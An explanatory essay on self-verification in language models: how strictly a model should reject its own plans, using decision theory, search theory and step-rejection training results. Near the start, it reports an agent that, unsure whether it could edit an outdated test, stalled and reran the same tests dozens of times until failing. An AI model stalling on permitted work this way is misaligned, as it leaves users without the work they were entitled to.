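# How strictly a capable AI model should reject its own intermediate plans

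## What it means for a model to reject its own plan

Language models now do much of their work in several steps, either reasoning at length before answering or acting as agents that read files, run commands and edit code until they finish a task. After each proposal along the way, the model either continues or drops it and tries again. A model that drops too many proposals throws away sound work, uses more computation and may never finish, while one that drops too few builds on its own mistakes. Researchers study this choice under names such as self-verification, self-correction and step rejection.

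*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent got stuck on this choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trying to fix a real issue in the web framework Django, using Mini-SWE-Agent, an open-source framework that gives a model shell access to a code repository. At step 66 the agent applied a patch, and one test still failed because it checked for the old behavior, which the issue asked to remove. The agent worked this out and saw that it could either update the outdated test, which was the right answer, or redesign the patch to keep the old behavior. But it could not settle whether its instructions allowed it to edit tests. It ran one group of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, with no new patch in between, until it ran out of steps and failed.

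The agent had other options at step 66. It could have kept its plan and updated the test, revised the patch, started again from a different design, stopped and submitted what it had, or asked the user, if one had been available. Revising the patch would have rejected part of the plan and starting again would have rejected all of it, but the agent did something closer to refusing to decide.

An *intermediate plan* is a course of reasoning or action that the model has proposed but not finished carrying out. In the Django run, the plan was the patch and the idea of updating the test. A *step* is one piece of a reasoning trace or one action in a longer task, such as a single command. A *self-check* is any judgment a model makes about whether its own step, plan or answer is sound. The model did a self-check each time it reran the tests and interpreted the result.

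Judging whether an unfinished plan is sound takes some care, since nobody can grade it yet. The most useful concept is *recoverability*, which *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that the model still reaches a correct answer if it continues from a given point. An error does not necessarily prevent success. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Most research avoids the difficulty of judging plans by judging single reasoning steps, or complete answers that a grader can mark right or wrong.

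### The two ways to get it wrong

A model is correct when it accepts sound work or rejects flawed work. Discarding sound work is a *false rejection*, and continuing with flawed work is a *false acceptance*.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents that fail after reaching the right code, describes an agent that wrote a patch identical to the reference solution at turn 34. Fourteen steps later it attempted the same fix again, replaced a larger block of text than it needed to, and accidentally deleted a line that the program depended on. The agent may never have judged its first patch to be bad, but the effect was the same as if it had wrongly rejected it. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how often agents lose correct patches by testing every distinct patch they produced during their runs. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, between 1% and 8% ended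 with a broken one, depending on the model and benchmark. For GPT-6 Luna the figure was 4%.

A model can falsely accept a plan while being strict about its individual steps. According to *Failure as a Process*, 39% of all wasted execution came from agents that kept repairing the wrong cause, with one plausible fix after another. They abandoned each fix when it failed but kept the diagnosis behind it. A result about how strictly a model judges its steps therefore does not necessarily apply to its plans.

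### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose a model drafts 100 plans, 70 of them sound and 30 flawed. The share of flawed proposals before any check is the *base rate*, here 30%. A self-check sorts the plans into those that raise no suspicion, some suspicion or strong suspicion. The model can then discard only the strongly suspect plans, or discard everything that looks suspect at all. With invented but workable numbers, and with a second, better check for comparison:

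| Check | Model discards | Sound plans lost (of 70) | Flawed plans kept (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | strongly suspect only | 5 | 15 |
| Ordinary | anything suspect | 20 | 6 |
| Better | strongly suspect only | 2 | 7 |
| Better | anything suspect | 8 | 2 |

With the ordinary check, the stricter rule rejects nine more flawed plans but also fifteen more sound ones. The *threshold*, or strictness, is how much evidence of a flaw the model needs before it rejects a plan, and a stricter model needs less. Changing the threshold reduces one of two errors, accepting flawed plans or rejecting sound ones, but increases the other. Only the better check reduces both, because it has more *discrimination*, meaning it distinguishes sound work from flawed work more reliably at any threshold.

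Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint stimuli, gives measures of both discrimination and the threshold. Let H be the share of sound plans that the model accepts, F the share of flawed plans that it accepts, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a higher c means a stricter model. In the table, the ordinary check has a d′ of about 1.4 under either rule, while c rises from −0.7 under the looser rule to +0.1 under the stricter one. The better check has a d′ of about 2.7.

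*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to a related decision, whether a situation calls for any action. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it wasn't needed. The two models therefore need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from their accuracy scores alone.

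Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold deliberately. They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction that made it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted copy. Across four models, readiness to act changed with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose where a model had started out too cautious and fell where it had already been too ready to act. The study tested single decisions about whether to act, and strictness may be harder to separate from discrimination when a model judges a half-finished plan, but developers do seem able to adjust strictness by itself.

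*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) shows what happens when a model becomes stricter but its confidence hardly distinguishes flawed steps from sound ones. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters stated their confidence after each step of a math solution. At their first wrong step, they still reported 95% or more on average. Their stated confidence separated flawed from sound steps with a score of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Theron then overwrote the confidence tags. Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to re-examine its work whenever confidence was low, became stricter about flawed and sound steps alike. Changing the tag from 95% to 10% after a flawed step raised the share of correct final answers from 16.6% to 32.5%, but the same change after a sound step lowered it from 76.2% to 53.4%.

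### What different papers call the same error

The literature has no common vocabulary, and some terms have opposite meanings in different papers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, both study models that judge complete answers, and both use "positive" to mean a correct answer. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, judge the first complete solution that a command-line agent produces, and use plainer names.

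| Outcome | Zhou and colleagues, Lu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | true positive | correct pass |
| Sound, rejected (false rejection) | false negative | false alarm |
| Flawed, accepted (false acceptance) | false positive | missed error |
| Flawed, rejected | true negative | detected error |

Under the convention that "positive" means correct, the false rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate. Theron uses "false positive" in the opposite sense, to mean doubting a sound step. The meaning of "false alarm" also varies. Luo and colleagues use it to mean rejecting a correct solution, while Dong and colleagues use it to mean acting when no action was needed, which is closer to a false acceptance.

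Luo and colleagues found that, on average across ten agents, self-checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones, so the false acceptance rate was about 39% and the false rejection rate about 10%. Yet only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because most solutions were wrong to begin with. These averages imply that roughly two thirds must have been wrong before any check. If the same self-check were used on easier tasks with the same error rates, a much larger share of the solutions it passed would be correct.

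Lu and colleagues also define *verifier gain*, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the invented example, 70% of all plans are sound. With the ordinary check, 81% of accepted plans are sound under the lenient rule and 89% under the strict one, so the gain rises from 11 points to 19. The measure doesn't count the fifteen extra sound plans that the strict rule rejects, because it assumes the model can keep drawing new attempts without limit.

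### Where a check can sit

Some checks happen inside the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. The model writes "wait" or "alternatively" and changes course. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, treats such phrases as signs that the model is reconsidering. These checks produce no separate verdict, so a developer has no threshold to read or set. Lu and colleagues distinguish this spontaneous checking from a forced extra round, and suspect that models that already check themselves while solving a problem gain little from being made to check again.

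The forced round is a separate pass in which the model is prompted to judge its own work. The standard example is the method introduced in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and uses that feedback to rewrite it, for up to four rounds in the paper's experiments. The model can also signal that the work needs no further changes, and when it does so shows its threshold for rejecting its own work.

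A trained gate makes the threshold for rejection an explicit number. Xiong and colleagues build the gate by adding a small set of extra weights to a model and switching them on only for judging. The unmodified model proposes a reasoning step, the gate scores it, and the system keeps the step if the score reaches a fixed cutoff. Otherwise the model tries again from the same point. The system allows a limited number of attempts at each position, then keeps the highest-scoring one. A *rejection budget* also caps how many proposals the model may discard in one task. Once the model has used it up, the system accepts every new step, so the model can't keep rejecting forever, though it can still be wrong.

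Finally, the check can be external to the model, such as a test suite. Running code provides evidence that rereading it does not, but the check can also be wrong, as in the Django run, where the failing test was out of date. In *ExecCritic* (2026), coding agents revise their patches against a generated test, and the repair instructions include a warning that the test may be incomplete or wrong. If the patch still fails after the fifth revision, the system submits the latest version anyway.

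It is doubtful that tests an agent writes for itself count as an outside check. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend software in successive stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's own test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own test barely predicted the hidden test results. Presumably an agent that misreads the specification writes the same mistake into both the test and the code.

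### From Self-Refine to models that check themselves

In early 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine, a self-revision method, improved results by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. The gains were large on open-ended tasks such as writing dialogue, but at most 0.2 points on math problems. ChatGPT's feedback on the math problems was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although its first answers were wrong on about a quarter of them, so at least three in four wrong answers must have received that feedback.

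In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, where a model reviews its complete answer with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not reject an answer that was already right. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful case of self-correction on general tasks that relied only on feedback from a prompted model. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning did help.

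Reasoning models reconsider their work without being told to. DeepSeek's developers reported that, while they were training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, it had an "aha moment" when it began to go back over what it had already written. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, reports that the base model already produced words like "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The trained model reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

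## When rejecting a plan is worth its cost

Suppose a model has drafted a plan and estimates that it is flawed with probability p. Let R be the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. If the model continues, its expected loss is pA. If it rejects the plan, its expected loss is (1 − p)R. Rejecting is cheaper when pA > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

p > R/(R + A).

If accepting a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one are equally harmful, the model should reject only plans that are more likely flawed than sound. If accepting a flawed plan is four times as harmful, the model should reject any plan with more than a 20% chance of a flaw, which means discarding some plans that are probably fine. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a developer doesn't need to know the size of either one.

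Elkan warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, which is an easy way to get the ratio wrong. Suppose a redraft costs 1 and carrying out a flawed plan costs 5. Rejecting a plan requires a redraft whether or not the plan was sound, so carrying out a flawed plan costs only 4 more than rejecting it. With R = 1 and A = 4, the threshold is 20%. Setting A = 5 would ignore the redraft and wrongly lower the threshold to 17%.

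This version, with a fixed penalty for rejecting, is the reject option that Chow introduced for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system declines to classify an input when the expected loss from an error exceeds that penalty.

Signal detection theory leads to the same rule, stated in terms of evidence. Let b be the base rate of flawed plans. By Bayes' theorem, the model should reject when

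P(evidence | flawed) / P(evidence | sound) > (R/A) × (1 − b)/b.

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to a flaw. The right side is the threshold, which depends on the base rate of flawed plans as well as on A and R. With A = 4R and 40% of plans flawed, the model should reject even on evidence that mildly favors the plan. With 5% flawed, it should reject only if the evidence is at least 4.75 times as likely to appear when a plan is flawed as when it is sound.

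For an unfinished plan, p should be the probability that continuing will fail, which is one minus recoverability.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, applied Chow's rule to agents that answer questions from a hospital database. A separate classifier read each agent's transcript and estimated whether its complete answer was correct. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost 1, 4 or 9 points, so the system withheld answers with more than a 50%, 20% or 10% chance of being wrong, respectively. With the 1-point penalty, the rule raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers from 54% to 69% but reduced the share of questions it answered from 84% to 55%.

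At the highest penalty, GPT-4o without the rule averaged −3.02 points per question. With the rule, the system withheld nearly everything and scored +0.03, the same as refusing every question. Withholding was right given the penalty, but it also means no threshold could have made this agent useful at those stakes without better answers or a better check.

### Base rates and repeated checks

The same check can be worth obeying on hard tasks and worth ignoring on easy ones. Take a check that catches 80% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and run it on 1,000 plans:

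| | 40% of plans flawed | 5% of plans flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected | 320 | 40 |
| Sound plans rejected | 60 | 95 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 84% | 30% |
| Share of accepted plans that are flawed | 13% | 1% |
| Obeying the check pays if A/R is between | 0.19 and 6.75 | 2.4 and 85.5 |

The check is equally good in both columns. At the lower base rate, most of its rejections are wrong only because there are many more sound plans for it to reject by mistake.

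The last row combines this with the harm from each kind of error. At a base rate of 5%, obeying the check avoids 40 false acceptances and causes 95 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. At a base rate of 40%, the check passes 80 flawed plans along with 540 sound ones, so if a false acceptance does more than 6.75 times as much harm as a false rejection, even the plans that pass are too risky to use. Much the same was true of GPT-4o on the hospital questions.

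A model that moves from hard tasks to easy ones can correct its estimates for the new base rate. Elkan proves a formula equivalent to multiplying the odds of a flaw by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. If a check calibrated on tasks with 40% flawed plans gives a 60% chance of a flaw, the corrected figure for tasks with 5% flawed plans is about 11%. The formula assumes that flawed plans look the same on both kinds of task and only their frequency changes. That seems doubtful if the errors a model makes on easy tasks are the hardest to spot.

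False rejections also accumulate when a model checks every step. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a sound 50-step plan passes without a rejection with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. On average, the model writes about 51 steps to complete the plan if it redoes only the rejected steps, but about 87 if every rejection sends it back to the beginning. To pass 90% of sound 50-step plans without a rejection, the check would need a false rejection rate of about 0.2% per step. These figures assume that false rejections at different steps are independent. A check that repeatedly rejects one kind of sound step would concentrate its false rejections in fewer plans.

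### Comparing a plan with its replacement

R and A, which we have taken as given so far, both depend on what the model would do instead. Rejecting a sound plan does little harm if the next one will probably be just as good, and rejecting a flawed plan helps little if the next one will probably be flawed too.

Economists treat this as a search problem. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps the best reward she has found. For a language model, opening a box corresponds to drafting and judging a plan.

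Let V be the value of a fresh plan, c the cost of drawing one, and v the value of the best plan so far. Another draft improves on v by max(V − v, 0), since the model can go back to the old plan if the new one is worse. The draft is worth its cost as long as the average improvement is greater than c. The model's standard r is the value at which the two are equal:

E[max(V − r, 0)] = c.

The model should reject plans worth less than r and accept the first one worth more. This rule compares stopping now with drawing only one more plan, but it remains optimal when the model can draw many more because the best plan so far never gets worse. If drawing another plan isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later either.

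Suppose c = 0.02 and a weak planner produces plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average improvement over r is (1 − r)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives r = 1 − √0.04 = 0.80. This planner should reject 80% of its plans, and needs five drafts on average. A strong planner produces plans whose values are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Its average improvement is 5(1 − r)²/2, which gives r = 0.91. Despite this higher threshold, it should reject only 55% of its plans, and needs 2.2 drafts on average.

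The strong planner's standard, r, is higher because its plans are better, but it rejects fewer of them because they vary less. If every plan improved by the same amount, r would rise by that amount and the model would reject just as often. The rejection rate also depends on how much each draft subtracts from the payoff. If that amount is 0.10, the strong planner should accept every first draft, while the weak one should still reject 55%.

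The search rule also gives the losses that the first rule needs. Suppose a plan's value is its probability of success, so a sound plan is worth 1 and a flawed one 0. Starting again is worth r on average, after deducting for the drafts. Discarding a sound plan then loses R = 1 − r, keeping a flawed one loses A = r, and the threshold R/(R + A) is 1 − r. The weak planner should reject a plan if the chance of a flaw is more than 20%, and the strong planner should reject it if the chance is more than 9%.

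When plans differ in kind, Weitzman's rule is to try the one with the highest r first, which isn't always the one with the highest expected value. In his example, a research department can develop one technology for 15 that saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability, or another for 20 that saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. After discounting for time, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. Yet the department should start with the second, because the first is still available if the second fails. Similarly, a model with a safe plan and an ambitious one may do better to try the ambitious one first, if failure leaves the safe plan intact.

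In practice the model doesn't know the distribution of V. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimated it while sampling complete responses from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored each response. After a minimum number of samples, the algorithm estimated the upper end of the score distribution, computed a deliberately high estimate of r, and stopped once the best score exceeded that estimate. It matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of responses and keeping the best, with 15–35% fewer responses. Kalayci and colleagues also found that typical scores varied a lot between prompts, so they had to define a good response relative to what the model could produce for that prompt. I think the same is probably true of plans, and a fixed pass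 mark would be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

### When another check is worth its cost

A model can also pause and examine the plan it already has. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a game-playing program should decide whether to keep thinking or make its move. They defined the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states this value as the expected improvement in the final decision, assuming the program continues optimally afterwards, minus a penalty for the computing used. The program should act when no computation has a positive value.

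A check that can't change the decision is therefore worth nothing. Suppose starting again is worth 0.80, as it is for the weak planner, and the model's current plan has a 15% chance of a flaw. The check from the table above catches 80% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Rejecting the plan whenever the check flags it raises the expected value from 0.85 to 0.93, so the check is worth up to 0.08. A plan with only a 2% chance of a flaw is still 86% likely to be sound after the check flags it. That is better than starting again, so the model would continue either way and should skip the check. The agent in the Django run did checks of this kind when it kept rerunning the same tests on an unchanged patch.

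Calculating the value of a whole sequence of checks is hard, so Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, evaluated each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that this shortcut tends to make a program stop computing too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence. For example, three failed tests may be enough to abandon a plan when one is not.

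Hay and colleagues also proved that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the plan with a 15% chance of a flaw, perfect information would raise the expected value by 0.12, from 0.85 to 0.97. If each check costs 0.02, the best policy averages at most six checks. A single run can take longer if the evidence keeps switching direction, so one long run doesn't prove that the model's threshold is wrong.

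Language models can follow rules like these if they have the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, a puzzle with three boxes and one prize. It could guess a box or first accept a penalty to look inside one. The model followed the optimal policy in 94% of cases when the prompt included the probability for each box and in 23% when it didn't, though it could hardly be expected to find that policy without the probabilities. A more informative result came from a task in which a model had to read data files of uncertain format. After reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for testing. When it was given estimated probabilities for the formats, its choices varied with the penalties. Both tasks concern whether to check before committing, which is simpler than judging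 a long plan.

A model can also adopt a new plan without checking it. In Weitzman's search problem, Pandora must open a box before she can take what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the order of search and the stopping rule can change. Skipping the check is most attractive to a strong planner, whose unchecked plans are usually good.

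### What changes when the assumptions fail

The search rule assumes that the model evaluates each plan without error. If its check is no better than chance, the weak planner should value every plan at the average, 0.5. Its standard then falls from 0.80 to 0.48, so it should accept its first draft. With a moderately good check, whose calibrated estimates are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the standard is 0.57. A model that is bad at telling good plans from bad ones should therefore reject less, even if many of its plans are flawed.

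This only works if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that plans given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. For this reason, Song and colleagues calibrated their classifier before applying Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. Elkan suggests finding the threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

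The draws may not be independent either. A model that has misread a task will often misread it again. If half of the weak planner's new drafts repeat the old plan, a new plan takes twice as many drafts on average, and the standard falls to 0.72. If all of them do, rejecting is pointless unless the model changes something else, such as its diagnosis of the problem. Rejected plans can also be evidence that the task is hard and that later plans will be poor. Weitzman thought the best strategy could become very complicated when rewards are correlated, but *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a reservation-price rule remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search.

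A model that saves its earlier plans can stay strict for longer when it has a limited number of drafts. If the drafts all come from the same planner, the standard stays at 0.80 until the last one, and the model then uses the best plan it has. But if the model can't recover a rejected plan, for example because an agent has overwritten its code, the standard has to fall as the drafts run out. The weak planner should then keep any plan worth more than 0.72 when it has five drafts left, 0.60 with two left, and 0.48 with one left.

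Weitzman also left out projects that can be abandoned halfway, as intermediate plans usually can. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied this case with partial reasoning traces. Their rule abandons a trace when the estimated probability of a correct final answer falls below the value of a fallback, such as passing the question to a stronger model. They proved that, with exact estimates, this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing. But it can do worse than deciding later if traces that look hopeless early often recover.

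Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. Without the rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43% of a set of competition problems. When the rule abandoned 90% of its attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Adding random noise to the estimates gradually reduced the gains, and reduced them more on the harder of two benchmarks.

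Their fallback has the same value throughout, and they note that a nearly solved question is worth continuing even at moderate confidence. Suppose carrying out a plan takes effort worth 0.20, on top of drafting it. For the weak planner, starting again is then worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A half-finished plan needs only another 0.10 of effort, so it is worth keeping if its chance of success is above 0.70. For a plan the model hasn't started, the threshold is 0.80. The work already done lowers the threshold only because it reduces the effort remaining.

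## How a model can be trained to reject single reasoning steps

All of these rules need a way to tell work that will succeed from work that won't. Xiong and colleagues trained their gate to do this for three open reasoning models, in a method called Self-Step Rejection. The gate judges segments that they call steps. Each step can be up to 2,048 tokens long, roughly 1,500 words, and Qwen3-14B needed only about nine per problem. A step may therefore contain a whole approach to a subproblem, though the method never judges a complete plan.

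### Why the effect of one step is hard to measure

Let V(p) be the recoverability of a partial solution p. Xiong and colleagues estimated it by having the model continue from p several times and taking the fraction of continuations that reached the correct answer. If 12 of 16 succeed, the estimate is 0.75. The obvious way to judge a step is by how much adding it changes V.

That change is the difference between two noisy estimates, and it is usually small. In one solution by Qwen3-14B, estimated recoverability fell from 0.89 to 0.19, but no single paragraph produced a statistically clear fall. The average change from one paragraph to the next was about −0.05. To detect a difference δ between two success rates near μ with 80% power, the number of continuations needed at each end is about

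n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² μ(1 − μ)/δ².

With δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, this gives about 1,600 continuations before the step and another 1,600 after it. Sixteen at each point are enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.5 or more. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much individual sentences matter to a model's answer, used 100 continuations with each sentence and 100 without it, enough to detect changes of about 0.2 or more.

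Some steps do have large effects. Across the five benchmarks in the study, between 2% and 24% of the changes from one step to the next, depending on the model, could be distinguished from noise with 16 continuations at each end. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions by the smaller Qwen3-4B and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points. In the examples they show, the success rate started high, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The damage can therefore come all at once or build up gradually, but either way the total fall in success rate since the start is easier to detect than the effect of a typical step.

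### Labeling the first clear fall

Xiong and colleagues therefore compared the model's chance of success at each point in a solution with V₀, its chance before it has written anything. They set a barrier at 0.7V₀, which is 30% below the starting chance. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, the barrier is 0.56. A fixed drop of 0.3 wouldn't work for every problem, because a chance that starts at 0.2 can't fall that far.

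The labeling procedure goes through a sampled solution from the beginning. After each step it does the following:

1. Sample 8 continuations, and add more, up to 16, if recoverability is too close to the barrier to call.
2. If recoverability is clearly above the barrier, label the step "accept" and go on to the next one.
3. If it is clearly below, label the step "reject" and stop.
4. If it is still unclear after 16 continuations, leave the step out of the training data and go on.

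With the barrier at 0.56, a step with 13 successes out of 16 would be labeled "accept," one with 5 would be labeled "reject," and one with 9 would get no label. A success rate counts as clearly above or below the barrier if it differs from it by more than one standard error. This is a loose standard, so some labels will be wrong.

The procedure stops at the first rejected step because a mistake there can give later steps low recoverability even when they are sound. Xiong and colleagues also tried labeling every step below the barrier as bad. This lowered Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 64.6% to 57.1% and raised its token use from 1.21 to 1.62 times that of a single ordinary attempt. Presumably the system was rewriting sound steps that followed an earlier mistake, which uses tokens and leaves the mistake in place.

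Recoverability is also different from correctness, which matters if the aim is to find errors. A model may recover from a mistaken step by noticing the mistake, and it may fail to reach the right answer after a correct one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifiers trained on steps labeled in different ways. Those trained on labels from sampled continuations did worst on a test of finding wrong steps, behind those trained on labels from another language model or from people, even though they had the largest dataset. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise treats labels from sampled continuations as noisy measures of correctness.

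Recoverability is a better basis for deciding whether to continue. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's first attempt at a step recast the remaining count as a matching problem but never obtained the number. Self-Step Rejection discarded the attempt, although it contained no obvious error. The second attempt derived the count, and the solution was correct.

A system can also score each step separately for correctness and for the predicted chance of eventual success, then use both scores, as Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 61.8% with correctness alone, 62.4% with predicted success alone and 63.1% with both. These differences are small, and under a weaker setting of the acceptance rule, predicted success alone did clearly worse than correctness alone (57.5% against 61.0%).

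### Training the gate

The gate's extra weights are an adapter made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard fine-tuning technique. To score a step, the system gives the adapted model the problem, the solution so far, the new step and a marker. It then reads how strongly the model favors "+" and "−" as the next token. If these two raw scores are ℓ₊ and ℓ₋, and z = ℓ₊ − ℓ₋, the gate's score is

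score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The cutoff for this score is η. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success, so a developer can't use it directly in the cost rule. Xiong and colleagues instead chose η to give a target rejection rate of 17.8%, the rate they had measured when they used true recoverability estimates, rather than the gate, to make the decisions.

A gate trained only on the "accept" and "reject" labels could do well by recognizing hard problems, or the late stages of long solutions. Neither helps it choose between two versions of the same next step, which is the choice it actually faces. As in the optimal-search rule, a candidate has to be compared with what the model would write instead. Xiong and colleagues therefore sampled several candidates from the same point and added a training loss for each pair of a good candidate i and a bad candidate j:

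loss = log(1 + e^(−(zᵢ − zⱼ))).

The loss shrinks as the gate scores the good candidate further above the bad one. Without this comparison, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy was 6.1 points lower.

The last stage of training uses only final answers. The model solves each problem eight times, with some randomness in the gate's decisions. Every decision in an attempt gets the same credit, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the average over the eight attempts. If six attempts are correct, each decision in those six gets +0.25 and each decision in the other two gets −0.75. Training then makes the decisions with positive credit more likely. This signal is crude because it penalizes good rejections in a failed attempt along with bad ones, but leaving the stage out lowered the score by 4.6 points.

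This stage did little to improve how the gate ranked candidates, but it raised the average recoverability advantage of accepted candidates over unselected ones from 0.094 to 0.121. The whole procedure used about 1,000 competition problems and took about 200 hours per model on one machine with H200 GPUs. The token usage reported for the method doesn't include this procedure.

### The accept-or-resample loop

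The system starts with an empty solution and a count of zero rejections. It repeats the following steps until the solution is finished or the context window is full:

1. With the adapter off, write a candidate step from the current point.
2. If the system has already made 12 rejections on this problem, keep the candidate without scoring it and move on to the next position.
3. Otherwise, switch the adapter on and score the candidate. If the score is at least η, keep the candidate and move on.
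4. If the score is below η, discard the candidate, add one to the rejection count and return to 1 from the same point.
5. After 8 failed candidates at one position, keep the one with the highest score and move on.

One difficult position can use up eight of the twelve rejections. If the budget runs out partway through a position, the system keeps the next candidate without scoring it, even if one it discarded earlier had nearly passed. Qwen3-14B rarely reached either limit. It averaged 1.3 attempts per step it kept, reached the cap of eight at 0.4% of steps and used up the rejection budget on 3% of problems.

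That 0.4%, or about once in 250 times, is much higher than chance would produce. The gate rejected 21% of candidates overall, and if each had the same independent chance of rejection, a position would need an eighth attempt only about once in 55,000 times. So rejections cluster at a few points where almost everything the model writes fails. Some of these points probably follow a mistake that the gate accepted earlier, which the loop cannot go back and remove.

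Raising the cap would not make the accepted steps any better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyzed a similar loop that gives up when it runs out of attempts. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects a candidate, α the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, and R the cap on attempts. They proved that the probability of completing N steps with no accepted error is at least

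[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

A higher R makes running out of attempts less likely but leaves α unchanged. For a nine-step solution, no value of R can guarantee 90% reliability unless α is below about 1.2%. This is a worst case, since it assumes the model never repairs an error it has accepted.

A high cap also leads to fewer attempts than it might seem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task with 100 steps and a cap of 12 attempts per step could take 1,200 attempts, but the expected number is below 200 if half of all candidates pass.

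### What rejection added

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 293 competition problems from five sets: AIME 2025, the February 2025 and 2026 Harvard–MIT tournaments, and the easy and hard sets of OlymMATH. They compared it with random rejection, with majority voting over eight complete solutions, and with LATTS, which relies on an external verifier (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, *LATTS*, 2025). The table gives average accuracy, with token use relative to a single attempt in parentheses.

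| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
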